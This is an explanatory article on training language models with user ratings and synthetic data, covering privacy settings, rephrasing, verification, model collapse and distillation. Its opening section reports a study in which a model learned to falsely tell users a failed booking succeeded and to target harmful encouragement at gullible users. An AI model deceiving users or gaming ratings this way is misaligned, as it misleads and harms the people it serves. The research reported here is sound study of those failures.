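Five months before the GPT-4o update, Williams, Carroll and colleagues showed in simulations that ratings could teach a model to do much worse than flatter (*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, 2024). They trained Llama 3 8B on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from other language models playing users. In one setting, the model tried to book a ticket for the user, but the booking tool failed. Users disliked hearing about the error and could not see it, so the model learned to claim that it had made the booking.

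In another setting, users sought approval for harmful behaviour, such as taking drugs, and the researchers made only 2% of them willing to reward the model for giving it. The model learned to encourage that 2% and to give everyone else proper advice. It identified them from background notes that hinted they were gullible, but the effect also appeared when the notes differed in a way unrelated to gullibility. Paid raters also favour agreement, but a model usually has no information about the rater who will judge its answer, so it cannot adapt to that person's weaknesses.

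Standard benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity did not reveal the problem, since the model trained with 2% susceptible users scored about the same as the original. Adding safety examples did little to reduce the harmful advice, even when they made up 75% of the data. The researchers also had GPT-4o mini remove harmful conversations from the training data. In the booking task, the model then stopped lying, but it began to discourage users from travelling, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

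The team tested only simulated users and admits that some were unrealistic, so it is uncertain how often a commercial chatbot would meet people who reward harmful advice so consistently. The more general warning, that a higher average rating can hide serious harm to a small group, also applies to Meta's experiment and to GPT-4o.

### Defaults, retention and what remains in use after opting out

Consumer chats, including those of paying subscribers, can enter training at all three of the largest American developers. Organisations get different terms. OpenAI turns sharing on by default for its Free, Plus and Pro plans (*What if I want to keep my history on*). Anthropic (2025) gave existing users until 8 October 2025 to choose a setting, after which they had to choose one to continue.

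| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer chats | Used if the user's chosen setting allows it | Used unless the user opts out | Used while the "Keep Activity" setting is on |
| How long the company keeps them | Five years if the user allows training, otherwise 30 days | Not given in its guidance on training | 18 months by default; 72 hours with the setting off |
| What it may use after an opt-out | Feedback; chats flagged for a safety review | Possibly earlier chats, because the opt-out covers only new ones | Feedback, with recent chats; anonymised data |
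| Business accounts | Separate commercial terms | Not used unless the organisation opts in | Not used to train generative models |

Rating a reply can share more data than the user expects. If someone with Keep Activity turned off submits feedback to Google, the company also collects their last 24 hours of chats, including uploaded files and content from connected apps. Human reviewers may read this material, and Google keeps what they review for up to three years. Anthropic may also train on material that users submit with the thumbs buttons. It can use flagged chats to train the models that enforce its rules, regardless of the user's settings.

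People can keep a conversation out of training by using a temporary chat, which OpenAI and Google both exclude. Google says its business terms for Workspace customers also rule out human review.

### Privacy objections and the companies' replies

Critics object first to the default settings. TechRadar's *Your ChatGPT data automatically trains its AI models* warns that anything a consumer types can be used to train ChatGPT unless they find the setting that prevents it. OpenAI replies that it uses the data to improve its models and does not build profiles of individual users for advertising. Anthropic also says it does not build profiles or sell the data. In these replies, both companies describe what they do with personal details, but neither addresses whether people knew they were contributing training data.

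Another concern is how long Anthropic stores users' chats. According to heise online's *Opt-out required*, the company justifies keeping them for five years by the time it takes to develop a model, since models released today began development 18 to 24 months ago. Five years covers two or three such cycles, so the justification holds only if Anthropic uses the same chats for several generations of models.

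Removing a name may not make a chat anonymous, since a rare illness and a small town can be enough to identify someone. Google tells users not to enter anything confidential that they would not want a reviewer to see. But chats may also contain details about other people who never chose a privacy setting, such as the sender of an email that a user asks Gemini to summarise. In the European Union and the United Kingdom, Google relies mainly on "legitimate interests" as its legal basis for using chats to improve its models, and asks for consent only for some features, such as the use of voice recordings.

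Deleting a chat has limited effect once a developer has used it. Anthropic leaves deleted chats out of future training, but deletion does not change models it has already trained. The company warns that people's rights over training data are limited and that requests to exercise them are complex to carry out. Its notice on training data sets no fixed limit on how long it may keep personal data for this purpose. Once human reviewers at Google have seen a chat, the company keeps it for up to three years, even if the user deletes it.

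## Text that developers generate with their own models

Data from users covers only the tasks they bring, so developers also use models to write training data on demand. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI generated text, images, audio and video, and it lists safety and evaluation among the purposes of this data.

Developers commonly have a model rewrite existing web pages, solve problems whose answers a program checks, or criticise and rank answers according to written principles.

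### Rephrasing web pages

A developer rephrases a page by giving a model the text with an instruction to rewrite it in a certain format, then saving the output as a new training document. A blog post about tides could become a list of questions and answers, or a table of the moon's positions and the tides they cause. It could also become a maths problem: if high tides come 12 hours and 25 minutes apart and one is at 6:10, when is the next?

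Nvidia's Nemotron-CC project rephrased two trillion tokens, but researchers had not systematically compared different formats for rephrased text. Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues generated more than a trillion tokens to compare them in *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026), and used the results to build FinePhrase, an open dataset.

For each comparison, they trained a new model with 1.2 billion parameters on 21 billion tokens. Half of the tokens came from FineWeb-HQ, the pages that a classifier had rated most educational in a large web corpus. The other half came from FineWeb-HQ pages that Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model, had rephrased. The scores are averages over 12 tests of knowledge, reading, reasoning, common sense and mathematics. They are low because the models are small and were trained on little text.

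| Training data | Average score |
|---|---|
| Half original, half maths problems with solutions | 15.31 |
| Half original, half tables with a question | 14.83 |
| Half original, half varied question-answer pairs | 14.58 |
| Half original, half FAQs | 14.45 |
| Half original, half tutorials | 14.30 |
| **DCLM web text only (baseline)** | **13.77** |
| Half original, half continuations of the page | 13.73 |
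| Half original, half guided rewrites | 13.72 |
| Half original, half condensed versions | 13.17 |
| Half original, half Wikipedia-style paraphrases | 13.14 |
| Half original, half lists of facts | 13.11 |
| Half original, half summaries | 13.01 |
| FineWeb-HQ web text only | 11.82 |
| Half original, half textbook-style extracts | 11.81 |

DCLM was the best of the four web corpora tested, so it is a demanding baseline. The effect of rephrasing itself is easier to see against FineWeb-HQ, which supplied the pages that were rephrased. Turning half of that text into maths problems raised the score by 3.5 points, while turning it into textbook-style extracts had no effect.

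### Where the gain from rephrasing comes from

A larger generator knows more and reasons better. If rephrasing worked by passing on that knowledge, the version of Gemma with 27 billion parameters should have written better training data than the one with 1 billion. With the maths format, it did not:

| Size of the trained model | 270M generator | 1B | 4B | 12B | 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 billion parameters | 13.80 | 15.31 | 15.06 | 14.68 | 14.76 |
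| 6.2 billion parameters | 14.39 | 16.85 | 16.69 | 17.06 | 16.69 |

Repeated runs with different random seeds varied by 0.16 to 0.49 points, so most of the differences between generators above 1 billion parameters could be due to chance. The exception was the guided rewrite, an older and more complicated instruction that has the generator plan before writing. It scored 14.58 with a 4-billion-parameter generator and 13.72 with the smaller one.

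The gain therefore seems to come mainly from rearranging facts that are already on the page. Some of it may also come from training on text that resembles the tests. With SmolLM2 1.7B as the generator, the table format beat DCLM by 18.72 points on SQuAD v2, a test of answering questions about a passage. That difference alone adds about 1.6 points to the overall average, close to half of the lead that tables had in the finished dataset. The instruction for this format is to write a table followed by a question about it, so the documents closely resemble the test. On HellaSwag, a test of everyday common sense, the same format scored lower than DCLM, 7.66 against 9.25. Niklaus and colleagues warn against confusing better data with data that matches the form of a benchmark.

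Structured text can help train a model even when the text means nothing. In *Synthetic Pre-Pre-Training Improves Language Model Robustness to Noisy Pre-Training Data*, Guo, Peng and colleagues (2026) first trained a billion-parameter model on 65 million tokens generated by small, randomly initialised networks. They then trained it on web text with random noise added. It needed up to 49% less of that text to reach the same loss as a model without the first stage. In smaller trials, tokens drawn independently at random gave almost no benefit, so the patterns in the sequences must have mattered.

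Variety was more useful than neat formatting. Averaged over four formats, data from SmolLM2 scored 16.55 and data from Qwen 3, a model of the same size, scored 14.49. Qwen 3 followed the maths instruction perfectly in a sample of 1,000 outputs, while only 68% of SmolLM2's outputs contained a complete solution. But 115 of Qwen 3's outputs began with identical text, a repetition that Niklaus and colleagues call "template collapse". SmolLM2's most common opening appeared only three times. SmolLM2's fine-tuning had also included rewriting, which may explain part of its advantage.

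Most formats still needed to be mixed with original text. Models trained only on rephrased tutorials scored 12.32, two points less than with a half-and-half mixture, although models trained only on maths problems scored 15.20, nearly as high as with the mixture. Scores peaked when 60% to 80% of the text was rephrased.

Rephrasing could also increase the supply of usable text. Replacing half of FineWeb-HQ with rephrased versions of the least educational pages raised the score from 11.82 to 12.99. SmolLM2 generated the 486 billion tokens of the FinePhrase dataset in about 14,700 hours of processor time, while REWIRE, an earlier dataset of 400 billion tokens, took about 352,000 hours with a 70-billion-parameter generator. Nobody has shown that small generators are enough for leading models, which train on more than a thousand times as much text as these test models and might benefit from subtler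 rewriting.

### Generating problems and checking the solutions

A rephrased page can contain the original author's mistakes and new ones from the model that rephrased it. In mathematics and programming, developers can remove most errors because a program can check the result.

Suppose a model writes this problem: how many whole numbers from 1 to 99 are multiples of 3 or 5? The developer can turn it into training data in four steps:

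1. A short program finds the answer independently by counting, and gets 46.
2. The model attempts the problem many times. One attempt adds the 33 multiples of 3 to the 19 multiples of 5 and gets 52, because it counts six numbers twice. Another subtracts those six and gets 46.
3. The verifier compares each result with 46 and discards the wrong attempts.
4. The model, or a later one, trains on the correct attempts, including their reasoning.

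Zelikman and colleagues popularised this loop in *STaR* (2022). When their model got a problem wrong, they showed it the correct answer and asked for reasoning that led to it. A 6-billion-parameter model trained this way did about as well on a common-sense test as a fine-tuned model 30 times its size.

The verifier adds information that the model did not reliably have about which of its attempts are right. *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification* (2026) cites experiments in which training on a verified selection of generated data worked much better than training on all of the generated data without verification, and in some cases better than training on the full set of human-written data.

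Filtering a model's solutions with a verifier works less well on harder problems. For example, a verifier might accept every correct solution and, by mistake, 2% of wrong ones. If 30 of the model's 100 solutions are correct, the verifier keeps those 30 and an average of 1.4 wrong ones, so about 96% of the training data is right. If only one is correct, the verifier keeps it and almost two wrong ones, so only about a third of the data is right. A slightly faulty verifier can therefore spoil the data for the problems the model most needs to learn.

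Checking the final answer also does not show whether the reasoning was sound. Easy problems produce far more accepted solutions than hard ones, so developers can limit how many they keep from each easy problem and make more attempts at the hard ones.

Advice, essays and refusals need some other form of judgement.

### Criticising and ranking answers by written principles

Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the best-known method for such tasks in *Constitutional AI* (2022). They wanted to train a model to avoid harm without having people label harmful answers, so they wrote 16 short principles and had models apply them.

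In the first stage, a model trained only to be helpful answers a harmful request, such as how to read a partner's private messages. The researchers then show the model one principle, chosen at random, and ask it to criticise its answer. The model might point out that the answer helps someone invade another person's privacy. They then ask it to rewrite the answer to fix the problem. They repeat the process with other principles and fine-tune a model on the rewritten answers.

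In the second stage, the fine-tuned model writes two answers to each request, and another model chooses the one that better fits a given principle. The probabilities it assigns to the two answers become the label for training a reward model, so a probability of 0.8 for the first answer has the same effect as 80% of human raters preferring it. Reinforcement learning then proceeds as it does with human preferences. The researchers still used human comparisons for helpfulness.

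Crowdworkers judged the resulting model less harmful than models trained on human feedback alone, and it tended to explain its objections instead of evading the question. With too much training, however, it became harsh or added stock reassurances to most of its answers to hostile prompts.

The principles contain far less information than thousands of human ratings. Most of the judgement comes from what the model learned in pretraining and earlier fine-tuning, so the model can consistently misapply a principle. Gemma, for example, favoured agreement with users despite a constitution that discourages sycophancy.

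Developers have since extended the method from harmlessness to almost any quality they can describe, often with a separate rubric for each task. During training, DeepSeek-V4 grades its own answers against rubrics instead of relying on a conventional reward model, and reinforcement learning improves its judging along with its writing. According to the *DeepSeek-V4* paper, this makes the scoring very robust. But because the same network writes and judges the answers, it may overlook its own mistakes.

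### The arithmetic of model collapse

GPT-6 Astra was trained partly on its predecessors' output, and its own output may be used to train its successors. Repeating this process can lead to model collapse, in which variety and accuracy decline from one generation to the next. *Position* (2025) examined 28 prominent papers on model collapse and found at least eight definitions of the term, some of which conflict.

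A bell curve shows how variety disappears. Draw n samples from it, calculate their mean and variance, and use these to define a new curve. Then draw n samples from the new curve and repeat. If the variance is the average squared distance from the samples' own mean, its expected value after t rounds is:

expected variance = (1 − 1/n)ᵗ × original variance

The variance shrinks because the samples' own mean fits them slightly better than the true mean does, so they look less spread out than the curve they came from. With n = 100, each round loses an average of 1%, and 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37:

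| Rounds | 100 samples per round | 1,000 samples | 10,000 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 99% | 99.9% |
| 100 | 37% | 90% | 99% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 37% | 90% |

The centre of the curve also wanders, typically by about 0.8 of the original standard deviation after 100 rounds with 100 samples each. *When AI Eats Itself* (2024) illustrates both effects with 10,000 samples per round.

Statisticians often correct the shrinkage by dividing by n − 1 instead of n. That keeps the average variance constant over many repetitions of the experiment, but almost every chain still collapses. For example, if a variance rises or falls by 20% in each round with equal probability, the average change is zero, but one rise and one fall together leave 1.2 × 0.8 = 96% of the original. A few chains with a very large variance keep the average constant, while the variance of most chains shrinks towards zero.

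Rare facts disappear more abruptly. If one document in 10,000 mentions a fact, a new set of 10,000 documents has a 37% chance of omitting it (0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37). If the set does omit it, a model trained only on that set cannot learn the fact, and neither can later models trained only on that model's output.

*A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) points out that losses accumulate in this way when every round uses the same amount of data. Increasing the sample size each round can prevent this. If round t uses 100 × t² data points, about 98% of the expected variance remains no matter how many rounds follow, but the hundredth round needs a million data points.

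### The experiment that made collapse famous

*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) made model collapse widely known. The team fine-tuned OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, on Wikipedia articles. They cut the articles into blocks of 64 tokens and had the model continue each block for another 64, which produced an artificial dataset of the same size. They fine-tuned the next model on that dataset and repeated the process for several generations.

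Later models were worse at predicting real Wikipedia text. Their output became more concentrated on phrases to which the first model assigned a high probability, but it also included more and more strange passages that the first model would never have produced. Given a text about medieval church towers, the first model continued with muddled architectural history, while the ninth generation listed jackrabbits with tails of different colours. When the team kept a random 10% of the original data in every generation, performance declined only slightly.

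Shumailov and colleagues concluded that indiscriminate training on generated text causes irreversible defects, but their setup made the problem worse than it would be in practice. They used a tiny model and generated text by searching for the most probable continuations, which removes variety before training begins. In the harsher version of the experiment, they also discarded all human text after the first generation, which no developer has reason to do.

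### Keeping the original data

*Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) tested what happens when model-generated text is added to the old training data instead of replacing it. The researchers trained models with 9 to 125 million parameters on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Each model then generated a new collection of the same size. In one series of runs, the new stories replaced the old ones, and the loss on held-out stories rose steadily. In another, the new stories were added to the old ones, and the loss stayed level or fell.

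Accumulation also gives later models more data, which could explain the difference. The team therefore replaced the old stories with an equally large set of new ones. The models still got worse, though more slowly.

A simple mathematical case explains the result. Suppose a linear model has d parameters and trains on T examples per round with noise of variance σ². The expected error after n rounds is:

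replacement: σ²d / (T − d − 1) × n

accumulation: σ²d / (T − d − 1) × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²)

With replacement, every round adds the full effect of its new noise. With accumulation, the data from round i makes up only 1/i of the training set at that point, so its noise has 1/i of the effect on the parameters and 1/i² of the effect on the squared error. The table sets the first-round error to 1, so the total error with accumulation never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. The last column applies the same formula to a dataset of equal size made up entirely of new human data, assuming far more examples than parameters.

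| Round | Replacement | Accumulation | Only human data, same total size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 1.55 | about 0.1 |
| 100 | 100 | 1.63 | about 0.01 |

Accumulation therefore keeps the error from growing indefinitely in this model, but the generated data doesn't help. After 10 rounds, the error is about 15 times as high as it would be with the same amount of human data. Whether this counts as collapse depends on the definition. Gerstgrasser and colleagues define collapse as error that keeps growing, while *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) defines it as error significantly higher than with the same amount of natural data.

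In another experiment, image models trained on accumulated pictures of faces still produced varied faces after many rounds but stopped generating details such as glasses.

### Newer results, fresh data and verification

*Accumulating Data Avoids Model Collapse* finds the same contrast between replacing and accumulating data when language models are fine-tuned, and *Collapse or Thrive* confirms that complete replacement causes collapse in that setting. The original data need not remain a large part of the accumulated total. Its share falls to 1/G by generation G, as *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse* (2024) notes. *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) proves that a broad class of statistical models stays accurate even as that share approaches zero, provided that the number of samples per round grows slightly with the number of rounds. It also constructs artificial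 cases that break its assumptions, where models collapse arbitrarily quickly even though data accumulates.

Other theoretical results sound much more alarming. *Context Collapse* (2026) reports a proof that as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its dataset grows. This is consistent with the π²/6 bound, because an error can remain small and still stop falling. In the theory presented in *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?* (2024), later models stay very close to the first one only if there is exponentially less synthetic data than real data.

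Fresh human data helps by correcting drift in every round. In the bell-curve example with 100 samples, if 10 of them come from the original curve each time, the expected variance levels off at about 95% of its starting value. With only one, it levels off at about 66%. This helps explain why *Preventing Model Collapse* (2026) describes small, fixed proportions of human data as insufficient but larger amounts as effective. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) also reports that collapse typically appears within a few generations if there is too little fresh data.

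Verification also corrects drift, since a proof checker rejects a false proof no matter how many earlier models produced it. But verification preserves only the properties it tests. If one method of solving a problem becomes slightly more common in each generation, the others may disappear even though every remaining solution is correct. Developers therefore need to preserve variety separately, for example by starting from different web pages, as FinePhrase does.

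No published experiment has followed several generations of leading models trained with a realistic mixture of human, verified and rephrased data. Existing results suggest that a sudden breakdown is unlikely if a developer keeps old data and adds new sources. A gradual loss of rare facts and unusual styles would be harder to notice, because standard benchmarks mostly measure common skills.

### How much of the web AI now writes

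Developers also train on generated text that they did not choose to make, because their web crawls collect it. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) gives the most thorough estimate, based on 5.1 million pages sampled from 71 Common Crawl releases between January 2019 and August 2026. In the last release, about 24% of pages with at least 500 characters of text contained passages that AI had written or edited. The share was rising by 4.6 percentage points a year until January 2025 and has risen by 8.1 points a year since.

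| Pages in August 2026 | Share with AI-written or AI-edited text |
|---|---|
| All | about 24% |
| English only | 32.8% |
| English and another language | 20.2% |
| No English | 17.0% |
| .com | 29.5% |
| .org | 14.6% |
| .edu | 6.1% |
| .gov | 5.8% |
| Most central websites, by links | 11.6% |
| Least central websites | 27.5% |

Detectors make too many mistakes for a simple count. On English-only pages from before 2022, when almost no web text came from AI, the main detector still flagged 4.5%. On tests with known AI text, it caught about 72.5% of English examples but only 36.3% of those in other languages. The basic correction is:

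true share = (flagged share − false alarm rate) / (detection rate − false alarm rate)

If the detector flagged 25% of English pages, for example, the estimate would be (0.25 − 0.045) / (0.725 − 0.045), or about 30%. Visokay and colleagues use a more elaborate version that combines two detectors for pages with English text and lets error rates vary by page type. The estimate for other languages is less certain because more than half of those pages are in languages the team's tests didn't cover.

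*How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center study, found a much lower figure for English pages. It used the same main detector and flagged 10% of pages from July 2026, without correcting for errors. Pew's version raised fewer false alarms, about 1% on .com pages from 2021, so it probably also missed more AI text. It would have to miss about seven in ten AI-written or AI-edited pages to explain the gap between Pew's 10% and the other team's 33%. That is possible if AI only lightly edited many of the pages, but the difference remains partly unexplained.

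New pages contain far more AI text than old ones. Bestvater and colleagues flagged AI text on over a third of the dated pages published since ChatGPT's release. Only 10% to 15% of pages carry a date, according to Pew Research Center, and these are not typical of the whole web.

The style of new pages has changed as well. Between early 2023 and early 2026, em dashes and a group of words that models use often, including "delve" and "tapestry", became about twice as frequent. A model trained on these pages will learn the same style, even if its developer never deliberately uses generated text.

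### Filtering generated pages

DeepSeek's filter for mass-produced and templated pages targets repetition. It would catch 10,000 nearly identical product descriptions but probably miss a single article that someone polished with a chatbot.

A developer could also use a detector to remove suspected AI text. With the error rates above, filtering 1,000 English pages would remove about 238 of the 328 with AI text and 30 of the 672 without it (4.5%). The AI share would fall from 33% to 12%. On pages that mix English with another language, however, the main detector wrongly flags 28.5% of human text, so the same filter would remove much more of it.

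Ordinary quality filters may favour AI text. The DCLM classifier, for example, was trained partly on model-written answers. Selecting well-connected websites would lower the share of AI text, but a similar filter made the model worse in the DCLM experiments.

Old crawls still provide human text from the web before 2022. But developers need newer pages to teach a model about later events, and they have to decide how much AI text to accept in those pages.

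## Distillation: training one model on another's outputs

Web crawls pick up text written by other models by accident, but in distillation a developer deliberately chooses a teacher model to train its student, usually because the student is smaller and costs less to run. The distillation method depends on the developer's access to the teacher. Whoever runs the teacher can record the probability it assigns to every token in its vocabulary. Customers of a commercial chatbot usually see only text, and may not see the reasoning that came before the answer.

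### Matching the teacher's probabilities

Hinton, Vinyals and Dean named distillation in their 2015 paper *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*. They worked on networks that classify images and speech, and argued that the probabilities these networks give to wrong answers contain useful information. A network that recognises a photograph of a BMW may give "garbage truck" a tiny probability and "carrot" a far smaller one. A student network trained on the teacher's probabilities can learn that the first mistake is more reasonable than the second, which it could not learn from the label "BMW" alone.

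When a teacher is very confident, these small probabilities barely affect the loss. Hinton and colleagues therefore soften them with a temperature, T:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Here zᵢ is the network's raw score for option i, and pᵢ is the resulting probability. The normal setting is T = 1. A higher temperature brings the options closer together without changing their order, as these invented scores for the token after "Paris is in" show:

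| Next token | Raw score | T = 1 | T = 3 | T = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | 6 | 0.950 | 0.665 | 0.506 |
| Europe | 3 | 0.047 | 0.245 | 0.307 |
| Belgium | 0 | 0.002 | 0.090 | 0.186 |

The training program softens the student's probabilities, qᵢ, at the same temperature and computes the loss −Σ pᵢ log qᵢ. At T = 3, the teacher's probabilities push the student's towards 0.245 for "Europe" and 0.090 for "Belgium", whereas an ordinary label would push both towards zero. If the developer also knows the right answers, Hinton and colleagues recommend adding the ordinary loss with a low weight. They multiply the softened loss by T² because its effect on the parameters would otherwise shrink in proportion to 1/T².

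In an experiment on handwritten digits, a large network made 67 errors on 10,000 test images and a smaller one made 146. When the smaller network also learned to match the large one's softened outputs, it made only 74. The researchers then removed every 3 from the smaller network's training images. After they corrected its bias against answering "3", it recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test. It could only have learned what a 3 looks like from the small probabilities that the large network gave to "3" on images of other digits.

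Language models can use the same loss at every position in a text. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, the student then has 128,000 target probabilities at each position instead of one correct token.

### Forward and reverse divergence

A student with enough capacity could match its teacher exactly. A smaller one has to compromise, and the loss determines which compromise is cheapest. Developers usually choose between two versions of the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are:

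forward: D(p ‖ q) = Σ p(v) log(p(v) / q(v))

reverse: D(q ‖ p) = Σ q(v) log(q(v) / p(v))

Both sums run over every token v in the vocabulary, where p is the teacher's probability for the token and q is the student's. Hinton's loss equals the forward version plus a term that doesn't depend on the student.

Suppose that the vocabulary has only three tokens and the text so far is "Tides are caused by the". The teacher favours "moon", gives "sun" a fair chance because the sun also contributes, and almost rules out "wind". Two imperfect students differ from it in opposite ways:

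| | Teacher | Student that spreads its bets | Student that concentrates them |
|---|---|---|---|
| moon | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.98 |
| sun | 0.39 | 0.30 | 0.01 |
| wind | 0.01 | 0.30 | 0.01 |
| **Forward divergence** | | **0.31** | **1.13** |
| **Reverse divergence** | | **0.78** | **0.44** |

The forward version weights each token by the teacher's probability, so the penalty is largest when the student assigns low probability to a token that is likely under the teacher. For the concentrated student, "sun" alone contributes 0.39 × log(0.39 / 0.01) = 1.43. The reverse version weights each token by the student's probability, so the penalty is largest when the student assigns high probability to a token that is unlikely under the teacher. For the other student, "wind" contributes 0.30 × log(0.30 / 0.01) = 1.02.

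A small student trained with the forward version therefore tends to cover everything its teacher might write, even if it also produces some nonsense. With the reverse version, it tends to keep to the teacher's most likely choices and lose some variety. The PKU ML Agent Group's lecture slides *On-Policy Distillation* (2025) use the standard names for these tendencies, "mode-covering" and "mode-seeking".

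### Copying answers

Supervised fine-tuning on a teacher's answers requires only the answers, not the teacher's probabilities. If the teacher writes "moon" in 60% of its answers and "sun" in 39%, the average loss over many answers is again the forward divergence plus a constant, so copying answers is a noisier way of matching probabilities.

In early 2023, several teams fine-tuned open models on ChatGPT's answers and reported that the resulting models were nearly as good as ChatGPT. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues tested this claim in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023). They collected ChatGPT answers that users had posted online, including about 50,000 conversations from one sharing site. They then fine-tuned models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of this data.

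About 70 crowdworkers compared the best model with ChatGPT on 255 prompts, without knowing which model wrote each answer. They rated around 70% of its answers as good as ChatGPT's or better. But the models had not improved on tests of academic subjects, factual questions or programming, and sometimes did worse than before fine-tuning. When asked about two methods of reinforcement learning, one model copied the layout of ChatGPT's answer, with an overview, a list of differences and a summary, but got the content completely wrong. Crowdworkers without the relevant expertise could easily miss such errors, much as hurried paid raters do.

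Gudibande and colleagues concluded that imitation transferred ChatGPT's style but very little of its ability. Every answer in the training data demonstrates the style, but few or none contain any given fact. They also point out that the imitation data was about a thousand times smaller than a pretraining corpus. Starting from a larger base model helped far more than adding imitation data.

Narrow imitation worked much better than broad imitation. A model fine-tuned on 6,000 questions and answers that ChatGPT had written in the style of one factual quiz came close to ChatGPT's accuracy on that quiz. So few examples were unlikely to contain the test's answers, and they probably taught the model to use knowledge it already had.

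### Copying written reasoning

The strongest early counterexample came from DeepSeek in January 2025. The company had trained DeepSeek-R1 with reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. It then used R1 to generate about 800,000 samples and fine-tuned six open models from the Qwen and Llama families on them, without any reinforcement learning on the students. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) compares these students with a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model that DeepSeek trained by reinforcement learning alone for more than 10,000 steps:

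| Model | AIME 2024 (mathematics) | GPQA Diamond (science) | LiveCodeBench (programming) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, the teacher | 79.8% | 71.5% | 65.9% |
| Qwen 32B, distilled | 72.6% | 62.1% | 57.2% |
| Qwen 32B, reinforcement learning alone | 47.0% | 55.0% | 40.2% |
| Qwen 7B, distilled | 55.5% | 49.1% | 37.6% |
| Qwen 1.5B, distilled | 28.9% | 33.8% | 16.9% |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 version | 9.3% | 49.9% | 32.9% |

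On every test, the distilled 32-billion-parameter model beat the one trained by reinforcement learning. Even the distilled 7-billion-parameter model beat the reinforcement-learning model in mathematics. The smallest distilled model also beat GPT-4o in mathematics, though it was well behind in science and programming.

Reinforcement learning can only strengthen what a model already does sometimes. In DeepSeek's early trials, small models tended to repeat themselves as their answers grew longer, and made no useful progress on AIME. Training on R1's text gave them examples of long, successful reasoning that they might never have produced themselves. But the comparison leaves out the compute used to train R1, and distillation took little compute only because a good teacher model already existed.

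These results contradict the earlier ones less directly than they seem to. A short answer shows a student the result, while a reasoning trace shows the method, including how to check a step and abandon a bad idea. Mathematics also depends more on method than on obscure facts. DeepSeek-V4 shows the same difference between mathematics and factual recall. After post-training, the small version, Flash, scored 94.8% on a February 2026 mathematics competition, and the large one, Pro, scored 95.2%. On Simple-QA Verified, the test of obscure facts, they scored 34.1% and 57.9%, a gap about as large as before post-training.

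Some of the useful ability that students gain may be stylistic. *Stepwise-Querying* (Yu, Wang and Wang, 2026) reviews earlier experiments in which students improved after training on reasoning that ended in a wrong answer. In one, shuffling or deleting the steps did more harm than wrong answers did. In another, students improved after training on artificial traces with the right stylistic patterns but wrong conclusions, though traces with correct conclusions worked better.

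Yu and colleagues found something similar in tests on school mathematics. Adding wrong solutions with many valid steps to a set of correct ones raised the scores of four student models by 0.6 to 1.5 percentage points, while adding wrong solutions with few valid steps lowered all four scores. A verifier that checks only final answers, the usual way to clean generated solutions, can therefore discard useful examples.

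### Teachers with hidden reasoning

Some commercial models show only an answer and a short explanation, which makes distillation harder but doesn't prevent it. Yu and colleagues used two Chinese models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GLM-5.2, as teachers and worked only from their visible text. They fine-tuned two older models as students, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, and tested them on mathematics and programming.

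Both students improved on all four tests with either teacher, by 3.7 to 16.3 percentage points. The smallest gain was on school mathematics, where Qwen had started at 90.1% and had little room to improve. The largest was on short programming tasks, where Llama rose from 72.1% to 88.4%. On harder programming contests, Llama still solved only 18.4% of problems at best, up from 10.9%.

A developer that hides its model's reasoning, for instance because it suspects competitors of copying without permission, can therefore expect only partial protection. The experiment doesn't show how much protection hiding it gives, because it didn't include a comparable student model trained on the same teachers' hidden reasoning.

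### On-policy distillation

A student that copies its teacher's text is trained only on text that the teacher would write, but in use it has to continue its own text. An early mistake may lead it to a situation that never appeared in its training examples. On-policy distillation avoids this because the student writes the training text and the teacher only supplies probabilities for it. Training then adjusts the student to lower the reverse divergence between its probabilities and the teacher's, summed over all positions.

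The version that needs the least compute uses only the token that the student wrote and gives it a penalty of log(q / p). For the student that spreads its probability across the tokens, the penalty is −0.41 for "moon", −0.26 for "sun" and +3.40 for "wind". Training makes the first two more likely and "wind" much less likely. Weighted by how often the student writes each token, the penalties average 0.78, which equals the reverse divergence in the table.

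Reinforcement learning also uses the student's own attempts, but gives each attempt only one score. In Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation*, for example, a student answers "21" to an arithmetic problem and learns that the answer is wrong, but not which step went wrong. A teacher can mark the token where the mistake began. According to McKay's *Thinking Machines Claims 30x Cost Cut for Training AI Models*, the lab matched the results of reinforcement learning with about a tenth of the computation, reaching 70% on AIME 2024. That comparison presumably leaves out the computation used to train the teacher.

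Shao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Token-Level Analysis of Sampled-Token Reverse-KL On-Policy Distillation*, compared the methods on the same students. The teacher was Qwen3-8B, and the prompts came from a set of 57,000 hard mathematics problems. The table shows average accuracy on MATH-500, a sample of competition problems, and AMC 2023, a school competition:

| Method | 1.7B student, MATH-500 | 1.7B student, AMC | 4B student, MATH-500 | 4B student, AMC |
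|---|---|---|---|---|
| No distillation | 56.4% | 30.0% | 57.7% | 39.1% |
| Matching probabilities | 56.5% | 30.9% | 47.4% | 32.5% |
| Copying answers | 56.3% | 32.2% | 55.4% | 32.8% |
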